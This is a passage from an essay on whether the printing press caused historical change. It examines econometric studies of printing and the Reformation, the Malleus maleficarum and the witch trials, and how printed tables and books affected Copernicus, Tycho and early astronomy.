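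Distance from Mainz may also stand in for regional differences in economic development. In the appendix to *Did Protestantism Promote Prosperity via Higher Human Capital?*, the economist Jeremy Edwards found that Prussian counties farther from Mainz were poorer in the late nineteenth century on three measures. The pattern became much less certain when he compared only counties within the same district, so at least some of it probably reflects differences between regions. He points out that the Rhineland, just downriver from Mainz, was the most economically advanced part of Prussia by 1815, and that its weak landlords and many small territories dated from the Middle Ages.

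Small territories could have mattered for religion too, since a town with a minor lord might have changed its church more easily than a town under a powerful prince. If the lands around Mainz were more divided than those farther away, distance from Mainz would have affected religion by a route other than printing. Rubin's controls for region and self-government would remove some of this influence, but perhaps not all of it. Jeremy Edwards thinks a variable based on distance is inherently very unlikely to be independent of regional differences that a researcher has left out.

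The dispute has changed little since. Zhao thanks Rubin for comments, but Rubin does not seem to have published a reply, and Zhao's paper is still available only as a June 2023 draft.

### Clocks and eclipses

Rubin had returned to the question before Zhao's criticism appeared. Boerner, Rubin and Severgnini (2021), in *A Time to Print, a Time to Reform*, ask whether towns with a public mechanical clock were quicker to adopt printing. Clockmakers did precise metalwork, and many were goldsmiths or locksmiths. Their skills would have made it easier to cast type and repair a press in their town.

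Richer or more enterprising towns might have bought both clocks and presses, so the researchers needed an instrumental variable for clocks as well. They chose solar eclipses, which some parts of Europe saw at least twice within a century between 800 and 1283. They argue that repeated eclipses made people curious about the heavens and so created demand for astronomical instruments, from which mechanical clocks developed. They estimate that a clock made a town 34 to 40 percentage points more likely to have a press by 1500. The argument is ingenious, but eclipses cross Europe in bands, so this variable also depends on geography.

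To estimate the effect of presses on religion, the researchers again used distance from Mainz, this time with 764 cities. They found that having a press made a city more likely to be Protestant by 33 percentage points in 1530, 42 in 1560 and 36 in 1600. This shows that Rubin's basic finding holds with different controls and a different estimation method, but it doesn't independently confirm his result, because it relies on the same instrument and on his data about presses and religion.

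But the pattern over time has changed. In the 2012 draft, the effect fell steadily from 52 points to 29, which Rubin took as evidence that presses mattered most at the start. In the 2021 article, the effect is highest in 1560 and slightly higher in 1600 than in 1530. The margins of error are too wide for either pattern to be reliable.

Boerner and colleagues also report two checks that weaken their estimates for 1560 and 1600. They calculated their margins of error by treating each country as a group of related cities. When they grouped cities by territory instead, as Rubin had in 2012, those two estimates were no longer statistically significant. They also tested whether the cities their equations predicted badly were close together, which would suggest a missing regional influence. They found signs of this for 1560 and 1600 but not for 1530, though they warn that the test is not strictly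 comparable for this type of equation. Their estimate for 1530 is therefore the least weakened by these checks, which is odd because Rubin's ordinary regression found no effect for that date.

### Competition between printers

All these studies treat a city as either having a press or not, although a city with one cautious printer was very different from a city with six who were desperate for work. According to Dittmar and Seabold, close to 40 percent of the cities with printing had only one firm, and just over 20 percent had five or more. Firms in the same city often agreed not to compete.

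In *Media, Markets and Institutional Change*, Dittmar and Seabold found that printers produced more Protestant material in cities where more firms were competing when Luther's protest began in 1517. A likely reason is that a printer with rivals would lose sales to them by turning down risky pamphlets, whereas a lone printer would lose little. Their work on prices showed that competition also made books cheaper.

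Cause and effect are again hard to separate, because a city full of argumentative readers might have both attracted more printers and welcomed Luther. Dittmar and Seabold therefore used printers' deaths as an instrument for competition. When a master printer died, any agreement among the local firms was likely to break down, and new printers quickly moved in. This increased competition among the city's printers for reasons unrelated to what its people wanted to read.

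In their 2017 draft, Dittmar and Seabold studied printers' deaths just before 1517. They found that the competition these deaths created increased religious printing after Luther's protest, with the strongest effect on Protestant works, and that differences in Protestant printing then affected whether a city passed laws establishing the Reformation. The 2019 version, *New media and competition*, reports the same links between competition, what printers published and changes in city institutions, and again supports them with evidence from these deaths.

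This instrument also has an exclusion condition, which is that a printer's death must not have affected the city's religion except by opening up the market. An epidemic, for example, might have killed printers and also shaken people's faith in their priests. Dittmar and Seabold can check for this by looking at the deaths of retired printers. An epidemic would have killed them too, but their deaths would not have opened up the market. They had complete records of such deaths only for German-speaking cities, but those are the cities that matter most here.

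Printers' deaths are a more convincing instrument than distance from Mainz. They did not spread outward from a single point, so Zhao's criticism mostly does not apply. But Dittmar and Seabold use them to compare cities that all had printers, so their results can't show what would have happened in a city with none. They conclude that competition mattered "rather than simply access to technology". If so, Rubin's figures are averages over very different situations, and the effect of a press depended on how the local trade was organised. It also depended on the ruler, since Duke Georg kept Leipzig's printers from printing Luther even though the city had plenty of competing printers.

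### What a local press could explain

Having a printing press probably made a German city somewhat more likely to become Protestant by the mid-sixteenth century. Rubin's main estimates for 1560 are all positive, whether or not they use distance from Mainz as an instrument, and separate evidence from printers' deaths also suggests a positive effect. The size of the effect is much less certain. Ordinary regression gives an estimate of about ten percentage points, while using the instrument gives about forty. Accepting the larger figure requires assuming that distance from Mainz had almost no connection with religion except through printing.

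Even the largest estimate would leave most of the Reformation unexplained. Rubin's data include 256 cities that were Protestant in 1600, and only 53 of them had a press by 1500. If all 53 had converted only because of their presses, early local presses would account for about a fifth of the Protestant cities. Some of the other 203 acquired presses later, and some, as in England, converted because a king decided it. In many, people could have read pamphlets that merchants brought from other cities. We cannot learn from comparing cities how many of those 203 would have stayed Catholic if no city had had a press.

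## Witch persecutions and the printed witch-hunting manual

Between 1450 and 1750, European courts prosecuted about 90,000 people for witchcraft and executed about 45,000 of them. These are the historian Brian Levack's estimates, used in *Ideational Diffusion and the Great Witch Hunt in Central Europe* (Doten-Snitker, Pfaff and Hsiao 2024). *Witch Trials* (Leeson and Russ 2017) reports that other historians estimate 100,000 to 110,000 prosecutions. Of the people tried between about 1520 and 1700, 60 percent were tried between 1560 and 1630, and more than half were tried within 300 miles of Strasbourg.

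The first printed handbook for witch-hunters, the *Malleus maleficarum*, came out in Speyer. According to the strongest version of the case against printing, which the historian Yuval Noah Harari uses as a warning about AI, this book was responsible for the persecutions. Doten-Snitker and colleagues think, more modestly, that printing spread an existing idea to officials who would not otherwise have encountered it, and that this led more cities to start holding trials.

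### An idea older than the press

Villagers had long believed that a neighbour could kill a cow or ruin a crop by magic, but for most of the Middle Ages the authorities did little about it. In 1258 Pope Alexander IV issued a rule to prevent prosecutions for witchcraft. But in the fifteenth century educated people came to believe that witches belonged to an organised conspiracy, a doctrine historians call the elaborated theory of witchcraft.

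Christopher Mackay's introduction to *The Hammer of Witches*, his translation of the *Malleus*, lists six beliefs that made up the theory: witches made a pact with the devil, had sex with him, flew through the air, attended assemblies he presided over, harmed people by magic and killed babies. These beliefs made witchcraft a form of heresy and treason, so a judge who held them could not dismiss an accusation as a quarrel between neighbours. He also had a reason to ask each suspect whom else she had seen at the assembly.

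No such conspiracy existed. The only evidence for it is the claims of people who already believed in it and the confessions they obtained by torture or the threat of torture, which disagree about the details. Mackay traces the theory to older slanders against the Waldensians, a group of Christians whom the Church had persecuted since the twelfth century. The theory first appears in four works written around the 1430s, and a modest number of trials had begun by then in the mountains between Lyon, Lucerne and Freiburg. Gutenberg did not yet have a press, so printing produced neither the theory nor the first trials.

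### The *Malleus* and its author

The main author of the *Malleus* was Heinrich Institoris (Kramer in German), a Dominican friar and professor of theology whom the pope had appointed as an inquisitor. In the *Malleus* he claimed to have had 48 women condemned, and within a few years he had raised the number to 200. Mackay finds little evidence for either figure. Institoris did investigate a group of women at Ravensburg in 1484, after a local chaplain asked for help finding who had caused strange weather and an outbreak of plague. Two of the women were executed.

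The next year Institoris charged eight women at Innsbruck. The local bishop objected to his methods, let the case lapse and wrote in February 1486 to demand that he leave the diocese. Institoris's book was on sale within about a year. Historians know this from the accounts of its printer, Peter Drach, which turned up in the 1950s as waste paper in the binding of another book.

The *Malleus* has three parts. The first argues that witchcraft is real, largely to give preachers answers to priests who denied it. The second describes what witches do, including how they cause storms and illness, and how to undo the harm. The third explains how to question, torture and sentence a suspect, and addresses secular judges as well as churchmen. The book also explains at length its claim that most witches are women, mainly in passages Institoris took from earlier writers.

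Institoris cites 78 authors and anonymous works in the *Malleus Maleficarum*, but he copied most of the book from three fellow Dominicans: the theologian Thomas Aquinas, the reformer Johannes Nider and the inquisitor Nicholas Eymeric. Many of the other citations came with the passages he copied. Eisenstein thought printing helped scholars notice when old authorities disagreed, but Institoris used old authorities to make a recent theory look as if the Church had always taught it.

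Doten-Snitker and colleagues think the book spread partly because it was practical. Mackay doubts that the third part was much use to a secular judge, because it drew on Eymeric, who had written for church inquisitors, and much of the procedure he described was used only in church courts. If Mackay is right, the book may have done more to persuade officials that witches were a serious threat than to show them how to hold a trial.

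The *Malleus* also carried impressive endorsements. One was a genuine letter from Pope Innocent VIII, written in 1484, before the book appeared, to confirm the powers of Institoris and another inquisitor, Jacob Sprenger. The papal office had copied the letter's description of the witches' crimes more or less word for word from Institoris's own petition, so readers who took that description for the pope's independent judgement were mistaken.

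The other main endorsement, from theologians at the University of Cologne, is more doubtful. According to a later source, two of the professors denied taking part, and the nineteenth-century historian Joseph Hansen argued that the proceedings were irregular. Mackay replies that a forger is unlikely to have left the irregularities in the document, and that the head of the faculty and a notary would have had to join the fraud. Historians also disagree about whether Sprenger, a well-known Cologne professor whom the book names as co-author, wrote any of it. Doten-Snitker and colleagues think he probably did not, while Mackay sees no good reason to reject his involvement. Whoever is right, a buyer in a distant city could not have checked the endorsement or the authorship. Johns found the same problem among London booksellers.

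Doten-Snitker and colleagues searched the Universal Short Title Catalogue and found 28 editions of the *Malleus*, printed in nine cities. Elsewhere they list a first edition, thirteen more by 1520 and fifteen between 1574 and 1620, which makes 29. Either number is unusually high, since most witch-hunting manuals had only one edition. More than 800 copies of the *Malleus* survive, three times as many as survive of the next most popular manual.

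### Measuring the book's effect on 553 cities

To test whether the book spread the trials, Doten-Snitker and colleagues studied 553 cities in and around the Holy Roman Empire from 1400 to 1650. They recorded the year of each city's first witch trial, using trial records that Leeson and Russ had collected. About a quarter of the cities held one. They dropped each city from the data after its first trial, because they were studying what made cities start holding trials. This left 125,163 city-years, each representing one city in one year.

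For every city-year, they counted the editions of the *Malleus* printed anywhere in the previous ten years. They also made a second count, in which each edition was worth less the farther away its printer had been. They did the same for people tried in other cities and for battles between Catholics and Protestants. The other variables included the weather, the city's position on trade routes and its form of government. In simplified form, their equation is:

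*Log odds of a first trial this year = a + b × recent editions + c × other characteristics + the city's own tendency*

The odds are the chance of a trial divided by the chance of no trial. The last term accounts for lasting, unmeasured differences between cities. The researchers estimated the equation with Bayesian methods. They started from a mild assumption that very large effects are unlikely, then revised it using the data to get a range of plausible values for each effect. The table gives their main estimates as multiples of the odds, so 1 means no association.

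| Difference | Odds of a first trial multiplied by | 89% interval |
|---|---|---|
| More editions of the *Malleus* anywhere in the last ten years | 1.30 | 1.03 to 1.73 |
| More editions, weighted by closeness | 0.88 | 0.63 to 1.07 |
| More people tried, weighted by closeness | 3.4 | 2.5 to 4.7 |
| More direct trade links | 1.27 | 1.12 to 1.45 |
| Links to other well-connected cities | 11.8 | 1.4 to 109 |
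| Free or imperial city | 4.8 | 1.8 to 12.8 |
| Member of the Hanseatic League | 0.12 | 0.04 to 0.32 |

"More" here means an increase of one standard deviation, a measure of how much a quantity typically varies. For editions, this was about 1.7 editions in ten years. The odds of a first trial were 29.7 percent higher with an increase of that size, an association that Doten-Snitker and colleagues call modest.

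The effect is modest when expressed as a yearly chance. As a rough illustration, about 138 first trials in 125,163 city-years is a yearly chance of 11 in 10,000 per city, and raising the odds by 29.7 percent makes that about 14 in 10,000. Among 500 cities that had never held a trial, there would be about seven first trials in a decade instead of five or six. But going from no recent editions to seven, the highest number in the data, would nearly triple the odds.

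The estimate for editions is also less certain than it looks, because the researchers report 89 percent intervals, while most of the Reformation studies use 95 percent. A rough calculation suggests that a 95 percent interval for recent editions would be just wide enough to include no association.

A city's links and government seem to have mattered much more. Free and imperial cities, which largely ran their own affairs, had nearly five times the odds of other cities. The figure for links to well-connected cities, 11.8, is the largest, but it is very imprecise, and the article may misdescribe its scale. According to the methods section, every continuous variable is measured in standard deviations, but a note under the results mentions only the variables for recent events. If the network scores kept their original scale of 0 to 1, then 11.8 is the odds ratio between the best connected city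 and the least connected one. A difference of one standard deviation would then raise the odds by only about 28 percent, much the same as the effect of the *Malleus*.

### A count that every city shares

A more basic problem is that the count of recent editions is the same for every city in a given year. If printers issued four editions in the previous ten years, the count is four for Augsburg, Lübeck and every other city in the data. The estimate therefore comes entirely from comparing years with many recent editions to years with few, not from comparing cities that had the book with cities that did not.

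The data cover 125,163 city-years but only 251 years, and the editions came in two bursts. Anything else that made trials more common across Central Europe in the same years would look like an effect of the book unless the researchers had measured it. The usual remedy is to add a separate term for each year or decade, which absorbs whatever all the cities had in common. But the count of editions in a given year is the same for every city, so a term for each year would absorb it too, leaving nothing to estimate. The total numbers of recent trials and battles are also the same for every city, so the effects of all three totals have to be estimated from the same 251 years.

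The count weighted by distance does vary between cities, so it could have separated the book's effect from other changes over time. Doten-Snitker and colleagues expected trials to be more likely near the cities that printed the *Malleus*, but found no such relationship. They reply that books travel, and that a copy's contents don't change with distance. This is reasonable, since Zhao found that Luther's pamphlets soon appeared in print hundreds of kilometres from Wittenberg. But it only explains why the test failed, and doesn't provide another test. The most helpful evidence would be a list of which city councils and judges owned the book, and when they got it. Some surviving copies may still have their owners' names in them.

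There is some direct evidence that officials used the *Malleus*. Nuremberg's council was consulting it by 1489 when considering charges against local people, and authorities in Trier used it to justify trials in the early 1580s. These cases show that the book could matter to a trial, but not how many trials would have gone ahead without it.

### Fifty years without an edition

If the *Malleus* drove the persecutions, trials should have increased after it appeared in print. The table lists the dates of its editions alongside the trials in Leeson and Russ's data.

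| Period | Editions of the *Malleus* | Witch trials in Europe |
|---|---|---|
| 1486/87–1520 | 14 | Almost none around 1500 |
| 1521–1573 | 0 | A slow rise, then a steep one from about 1555 |
| 1574–1620 | 15 | Peaks around 1590 and 1610 |
| 1621–1650 | 0 | Still high until about 1650 |

The manual's first fourteen editions had little visible effect for a generation. Trials then rose steeply after 35 years in which no printer had issued the book. The large hunt at Wiesensteig, in south-western Germany, took place in 1562 and 1563, during that gap. The hunts at Würzburg and Bamberg, among the worst, began after the second run of editions had ended.

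Old copies of the *Malleus* remained after printers stopped making new ones. By the 1520s it was the standard work on witchcraft in Central European libraries, and other authors borrowed from it. Doten-Snitker and colleagues also see its influence in the law code that Charles V issued for the Empire in 1532, which made harmful magic a capital crime. They argue that officials needed time to read the book, discuss it and see what their neighbours did. All this is plausible, but it fits badly with a model that counts only the last ten years of printing.

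The dates also suggest that printers may have been responding to the trials. The steep rise in trials began almost twenty years before the *Malleus* returned to print in 1574, when a publisher could expect worried magistrates to buy it. Doten-Snitker and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but answer that only five of the nine cities that printed the book held trials, and that three of those five held none after 1489. If local demand for persecution had led to the printing, they would expect more trials in those cities.

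This rules out only demand in the printer's own city. The *Malleus* was in Latin, and publishers sold Latin books to educated buyers across Europe. A printer could have reissued it because of trials two hundred miles away, even if no one in his own city was interested in witches.

Comparing countries further weakens the strong claim. Dittmar counted the cities with a press, and the other figures come from Leeson and Russ.

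| Country (modern borders) | Cities with a press by 1500 | People tried per million | Recorded deaths per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 56 | 50 | 5 |
| Germany | 40 | 1,373 | 574 |
| France | 39 | 225 | 90 |
| England | 3 | 326 | 100 |

Italy had more cities with presses than Germany did, but Germany had more than a hundred times as many recorded witch-trial deaths per capita. Scotland, which had no press until 1508, tried about 5,090 people per million. These figures are rough because they depend on which records have survived and which of those historians have studied. For Spain, the data include 1,949 people tried but only one death, while the historian William Monter puts executions by the Spanish Inquisition at barely two dozen. Errors of that size would not close the gap between Italy and Germany. Having many presses was therefore not enough to produce mass persecution, although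 the *Malleus* may have made persecution worse in places that were ready to act on it.

### Rival churches

Leeson and Russ attribute the difference between Italy and Germany to religious competition. In Italy and Spain, the Catholic Church had few rivals and could use inquisitors against them. In Germany, Catholics and Protestants both had to win people over, and a church could prosecute witches to advertise that it protected its followers from the devil. Trials should therefore have been most common where the two churches competed hardest.

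Nobody has good figures for how many Catholics and Protestants lived in each place, so Leeson and Russ measured religious competition by counting battles. They compiled data on 424 battles from Europe's religious wars and 43,240 people tried for witchcraft in 21 countries. Between 1500 and 1699, each additional battle in a country in a given decade was associated with about 8 percent more people tried. When they allowed for lasting differences between countries, this fell to about 3 percent. Battles one or two decades in the future had no clear association with current trials, which makes it less likely that the result reflects a long-term trend.

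Battles are an imperfect measure of competition for believers. Switzerland had four battles and tried almost 10,000 people for witchcraft, while the Netherlands had 54 battles and tried 369 people. Battles also became less frequent between about 1585 and 1615, when the trials reached their two peaks. Leeson and Russ call this a religious "cold war", in which the two sides armed and formed alliances. If so, battles were a poor guide to competition in the decades that matter most.

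Doten-Snitker and colleagues found that a city was more likely to hold its first witch trial when there had been many recent battles across Europe, but less likely when the battles had been close by. Perhaps cities near the fighting had more urgent concerns.

Competition could also have spread the trials without anyone reading a manual. In 1628 Protestants in Wertheim asked their count to prosecute more witches because Catholic Würzburg and Bamberg were already doing so. This fits the strong association Doten-Snitker and colleagues found between a city's trials and trials in nearby cities. They interpret a neighbour's trial as a sign that its officials had accepted the new theory, but officials elsewhere may have just copied the trials or given in to frightened townspeople.

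If printing helped the Reformation succeed, and religious competition then led to witch trials, printing would have contributed to the persecutions even if nobody had written the *Malleus*. Neither study measures this indirect effect.

### Weak courts and bad harvests

Another possible explanation is how much control the central government had over local courts. A judge who followed the ordinary rules of evidence would have found it very hard to convict anyone of flying to meet the devil. In *Taxes, Lawyers, and the Decline of Witch Trials in France*, Johnson and Koyama (2014) argue that trials were common where local judges could ignore those rules and declined as the central government gained control.

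To test this, they compared trials with tax revenue per head, their measure of state strength, in 21 French regions over three periods between 1550 and 1700. They reasoned that a government able to collect taxes reliably also needed courts that followed standard procedures. An increase of one standard deviation in tax revenue was associated with about half as many trials, after controlling for lasting differences between regions. Twelve regions held trials in the first period, seven in the second and three in the third.

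These results rest on only 63 observations, and five or six regions had most of the trials. The state also grew stronger in the same century that educated people became more doubtful about witchcraft. Johnson and Koyama tried to account for changes shared by all of France, but they could not rule out that doubt spread fastest in the regions the government controlled best. Leeson and Russ compared six countries and found that higher taxes went with fewer people tried, but not with fewer people tried per million. Scotland had one of the highest rates in Europe, even though its trials were more centralised than those in France and followed fairly strict legal procedures.

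Johnson and Koyama describe how local judges used printed books on demons to justify setting aside the usual rules. The French jurist Jean Bodin wrote that under regular procedure not one witch in a million would be punished. Henri Boguet, who also wrote a treatise on witches, called witchcraft "a crime apart" to which ordinary procedures could not strictly apply. A local judge could act on this advice only if no higher court stopped him, so printed books and weak courts may have jointly caused the persecutions.

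The law could also weaken the manual's influence. The code of 1532 that made harmful magic a capital crime also limited torture. Interrogators were not supposed to suggest answers to a suspect and were meant to look for facts that no innocent person could know. Many local courts ignored these limits in witchcraft cases.

In 1538 the council that ran the Spanish Inquisition warned its inquisitors not to believe everything in the *Malleus*. The book had evidently reached Spain, so ignorance of it doesn't explain why there were so few executions there. In terms of the four steps from a text to its effects, Spanish inquisitors were exposed to the book but did not believe it. Leeson and Russ would add that the inquisitors had little reason to advertise against a rival church, which is compatible with this explanation.

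The best-known alternative explanation is the weather. Europe was unusually cold for much of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, and people blamed witches for storms and failed harvests. The economist Emily Oster found in 2004 that witch trials were more frequent when the weather was worse, as The Economist's *Toil and trouble* describes. Leeson and Russ repeated her analysis with more trials and added Germany, which she had left out. They found somewhat more trials in colder weather, but the relationship was too weak to distinguish from chance. Doten-Snitker and colleagues found no link between a city's first trial and unusual temperature or rainfall in the previous growing season.

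These results count against the idea that a bad summer in one place led to trials there soon afterwards. They are weaker evidence about the effect of a cold century, because Leeson and Russ included a separate term for each decade, which, as they acknowledge, removes any effect of cold that all of Europe felt at once. The same kind of term would have removed any effect of the count of *Malleus* editions, but that count was never tested this way, so these studies don't show that the book mattered more than the weather. Johnson and Koyama also object to the weather explanation because many parts of Europe had the same bad weather and tried few witches.

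### Doubt in print

Printers also published attacks on the witch trials. In 1563, during the long gap between editions of the *Malleus*, the physician Johann Weyer published *De praestigiis daemonum* ("On the Tricks of Demons"). *History of the Christian Church* lists him as an early opponent of the persecution. Weyer believed in the devil, but he argued that many of the women who confessed were ill or deluded and needed a doctor. His book went through several editions in his lifetime. So while trials were rising most steeply, readers could find a newly printed copy of Weyer's book more easily than one of the *Malleus*.

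Reginald Scot, an English country gentleman, denied in *The Discoverie of Witchcraft* (1584) that witches had any real power and explained how conjurors did their tricks. Michel de Montaigne wrote in his *Essays* that to burn someone alive on a conjecture was to put "a very high value on your surmises". In 1631 Friedrich Spee, a Jesuit priest, anonymously published *Cautio Criminalis* ("A Warning on Criminal Justice"), which argued that torture would make almost anyone confess and name others, so that each trial produced the evidence for the next.

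None of these sceptical books stopped the trials quickly, and some provoked replies that spread the opposite view. Bodin added a refutation of Weyer to his own book on witches around 1580, and King James VI of Scotland wrote his *Daemonologie* (1597) partly to answer Weyer and Scot. Anyone who argues that the *Malleus* started the persecutions because it was printed has to explain why Weyer's printed book did not prevent them. One answer is that frightened magistrates found Institoris more useful because he offered them a way to act. Another is that judges chose books that supported what they already wanted to do, in which case neither author changed many minds.

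Doten-Snitker and colleagues did not count books against witch-hunting, so their estimate covers only one side of the printed argument. Adding nine other witch-hunting manuals to their count did not change the results. Estimating the effect of printing as a whole would also require counting the books by Weyer, Scot and Spee, and finding out which of these books the judges had read.

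## Scientific change and the printed book

For decades, printed attacks on the witch trials did little to stop them. Historians who credit printing with modern science think printed criticism worked better among scholars. Eisenstein built much of this case on astronomy, and the British historian David Wootton took it up again in *The Invention of Science* (2015).

For astronomy, the argument has three premises: an astronomer could compare many printed tables at home, later editions corrected the errors in earlier ones, and people in different cities could study identical diagrams.

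Wootton dates the scientific revolution from 1572, when the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe saw a new star, to 1704, when Isaac Newton published his work on light. In an interview with New Humanist, he said earlier breakthroughs had come from isolated individuals with little influence on their successors, whereas the press created a community of experts who tested one another's claims. He concluded that "there would have been no scientific revolution without the printing press".

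Wootton claims that printing was necessary, but not that it was sufficient. Claims of necessity are the hardest kind to test. According to a review in the New Statesman, he gives equal weight to telescopes and other glass instruments, a more critical attitude to authority, and a new vocabulary of facts and evidence. He also thinks historians tend to overrate new technology and underrate new intellectual tools. The reviewer suspects that part of the argument is circular, because if "modern" means whatever was new in the seventeenth century, then "modern" science began then by definition.

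### What Copernicus got from printed books

Nicolaus Copernicus spent most of his life as a cathedral administrator in Frombork, on the Baltic coast. The historian of astronomy Owen Gingerich writes in *The Astronomy and Cosmology of Copernicus* that printed sources largely made Copernicus's work possible. Copernicus bought a 1492 edition of the Alfonsine Tables, probably while still a student. The tables let him calculate where each planet should be on any date according to Ptolemy, the ancient astronomer who put the Earth at the centre of the universe. He later filled a 1515 Venice edition of Ptolemy's treatise with marginal notes.

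Some of these books changed Copernicus's mind on particular points. In a printed summary of Ptolemy, the German astronomer Regiomontanus pointed out that Ptolemy's theory made the Moon's apparent width vary much more than it really does. This error caught Copernicus's attention when he was a student in Bologna, as the encyclopedia entry *Regiomontanus, Johannes* describes. Decades later, a visitor gave him Regiomontanus's book on triangles, and he rewrote part of his own work after reading it, according to the University of Cambridge's *Early Modern Books*.

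The first premise is right about access, but it is harder to show that comparing books led Copernicus to put the Sun at the centre. He noted in the back of his copy of the Alfonsine Tables that Mars was more than two degrees ahead of its predicted place and Saturn one and a half degrees behind. Two degrees is about four times the width of the full Moon. The note has no date, but Gingerich compared the tables with modern calculations and found that this pattern of errors fits February and March 1504 almost uniquely.

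Copernicus never gave these errors as a reason for his new theory, and he could have removed them by adjusting a few numbers in the old one. His stated reasons were more philosophical. He wanted all heavenly motion to be composed of uniform circular motions, a principle he thought Ptolemy had violated, and he wanted a simpler arrangement in which the planets' order and motions fitted together.

Copernicus at first got his uniform circles by using a device that Ibn al-Shatir had described in Damascus two centuries earlier. Nobody knows whether the idea reached him from Damascus. Either way, several Islamic astronomers of the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries had worked on the same problem using only manuscripts, so Wootton's picture of isolated discoverers before printing is too simple.

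### Tycho and the rival tables

Tycho is a better example of someone who learned from comparing tables. After watching a solar eclipse in 1560, at 13, he bought a printed almanac that used Copernicus's numbers, according to MacTutor, an online archive on the history of mathematics. Three years later he was offended that such almanacs gave the wrong day for a meeting of Jupiter and Saturn. Inference's *Ptolemy versus Copernicus* describes his first recorded test of the two theories, on 1 May 1564, when he checked his own observations of four planets against two printed almanacs. Before printing, few teenagers could have owned both sets of predictions.

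But a reader can't tell which of two tables is right just by seeing that they disagree. Astronomers adopted the Prutenic Tables, the first set based on Copernicus, remarkably quickly after 1551. Gingerich finds this curious because nobody had the systematic observations needed to judge the tables.

| Tables | Based on | First printed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alfonsine | Ptolemy's theory | 1483 | Errors often of several degrees |
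| Prutenic | Copernicus's theory | 1551 | Little better on average |
| Rudolphine | Tycho's observations and Johannes Kepler's theory | 1627 | About thirty times better |

The large improvement came after Tycho had spent decades measuring the sky with huge instruments on the island of Hven, which the Danish king had granted him. The University of Cambridge's *Tycho Brahe and Astronomical Tables* gives the accuracy figure in the last row and adds that astronomers did not recognise the improvement immediately. Tycho learned from printed almanacs that there was a problem, but solving it took royal money, better instruments and Kepler's discovery that planets move in ellipses.

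Tycho also had his own press on Hven by 1584, but it spread his work less widely than one might expect. The University of Cambridge's *Tycho Brahe's Books* reports that he did not run the press as a business, and that he was so short of paper that he eventually built a mill to make it. He printed large editions of his works but gave away only a few copies in his lifetime, mostly to princes, nobles and other scholars. Hemenway (2009) puts the 1598 edition of Tycho's book on instruments at fewer than 100 copies.

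Tycho's catalogue of 777 stars was ready by 1592 but was not published until 1602, the year after he died. When he extended it to 1,000 stars, he sent it to potential patrons in manuscript. Johns treats Tycho's press as an exception that most authors could not have copied. Tycho controlled his books by keeping them out of the ordinary book trade, so his case is weak evidence for what that trade did for astronomy.

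### Misprints and bad copies

Astronomers saw early on that the second premise could fail. Regiomontanus, who set up his own press in the 1470s, warned that printing was "as harmful to men if it multiplies erroneous works" as it was useful when it spread corrected ones. The University of Cambridge's *Regiomontanus and Books* quotes the remark from his pamphlet attacking a standard textbook.

Numerical tables were especially hard to print accurately. They used far more numerals than an ordinary book, and a wrong digit looks as plausible as the right one. In samples of 1,442 planetary positions from each of two printed almanacs for 1510, one has 13 obvious misprints and the other has 7, or roughly one in 110 and one in 200. Smaller mistakes would not be obvious. Early printed maps had a similar problem. Eisenstein notes that sailors' hand-drawn charts had long been more accurate, though few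 people saw them.

Print also spread a misleading account of Copernicus's book, *De revolutionibus* ("On the Revolutions"). The theologian Andreas Osiander, who helped see it through the press in 1543, added an unsigned preface saying that its hypotheses need not be true or even probable. The preface appeared in hundreds of copies, and many readers could have taken it for Copernicus's own opinion. Some readers corrected it by hand, one copy at a time. Georg Joachim Rheticus, the young Wittenberg professor who had persuaded Copernicus to publish, crossed the preface out in the copies he gave away. Michael Maestlin, who later taught Kepler, wrote in his copy that he was now certain Osiander had written the preface.

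The third premise, about diagrams, held within a single edition but often failed when somebody else reprinted the book. In 1610 Galileo published drawings of the Moon as seen through a telescope. *Adrian Johns, The Nature of the Book*, Whitaker's review of Johns's history, reports that other publishers quickly made careless copies, and that reliable editions were almost impossible to find for the rest of the century. Tycho's pictures fared better because the publisher of the 1602 edition printed most of them from the original woodblocks and plates. Pirates had to carve new blocks, so their copies weren't exact.

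Even an honest printer could be unreliable. Johns describes in *Ten Things You Didn't Know about Your Books* how the authorities caught Joseph Streater during a campaign against pornography in 1688, shortly after he printed Newton's *Principia*, which set out the laws of motion and gravity. Whitaker thinks the edition succeeded largely because Newton kept watch over the printer.

Members of the Royal Society had similar trouble. In 1695 Nehemiah Grew, a former secretary of the society, published a Latin treatise on the medicinal salts in the spring water at Epsom. Two years later Francis Moult, a druggist who was selling the salts, published an English translation without Grew's permission. Grew complained about both the translation and the salts, but buyers had little way to tell whose version to trust.

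### Who read Copernicus

In *The Sleepwalkers* (1959), the novelist Arthur Koestler called *De revolutionibus* "the book that nobody read" and "an all time worst seller", according to Harvard Magazine's *The Copernicus Quest* (2003). If he was right, the most famous book of the scientific revolution had its influence without being read, and printing hundreds of copies hardly mattered.

Gingerich half agreed at first. Around 1970 he and another historian, Jerome Ravetz, speculated that more people then alive had read the book carefully than had done so in the whole sixteenth century. Two days later, in Edinburgh, he opened a first edition and found intelligent notes throughout, in several colours of ink. The initials stamped on the binding and handwriting samples from elsewhere showed that the notes were by Erasmus Reinhold, the Wittenberg professor who had computed the Prutenic Tables. This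 proved little, since Reinhold was a likely reader anyway, so Gingerich decided to examine as many other copies as he could.

He had seen 101 copies by the spring of 1973 and continued for about thirty years, recording each copy's condition, its owners and what they had written in it. His census lists 601 copies of the 1543 and 1566 editions. Times Higher Education's *On a paper trail of Copernican revolutionaries* (2004) puts the two print runs at about 1,000 copies together, while the London Review of Books' *The Book Nobody Read* says about half the copies printed survive, which implies a total of about 1,200. Either way, the survival rate is at least eight times the highest estimate for fifteenth-century printing. Owners evidently valued the book, but they could have kept it without reading it.

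The notes are better evidence of reading. Thomas Digges, the first known English Copernican, wrote "The common opinion errs" on the title page of his copy. Reinhold went through the mathematics, corrected some of the calculations and numbered each place where Copernicus offered alternative arrangements of circles. But he wrote very little in the first twenty pages, where Copernicus explains why the Earth moves. He copied onto the title page the rule that heavenly motion must be circular and uniform.

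By 1973 Gingerich had concluded that the book had few perceptive readers who took notes but many casual ones. Koestler was therefore wrong about its readership. The second edition was already evidence against him, because a publisher was unlikely to reprint a 400-page technical treatise that nobody had bought. He was closer to the truth about the idea the book is famous for today, that the Earth moves. Many of its closest readers wanted its methods of calculation and showed little interest in that idea.

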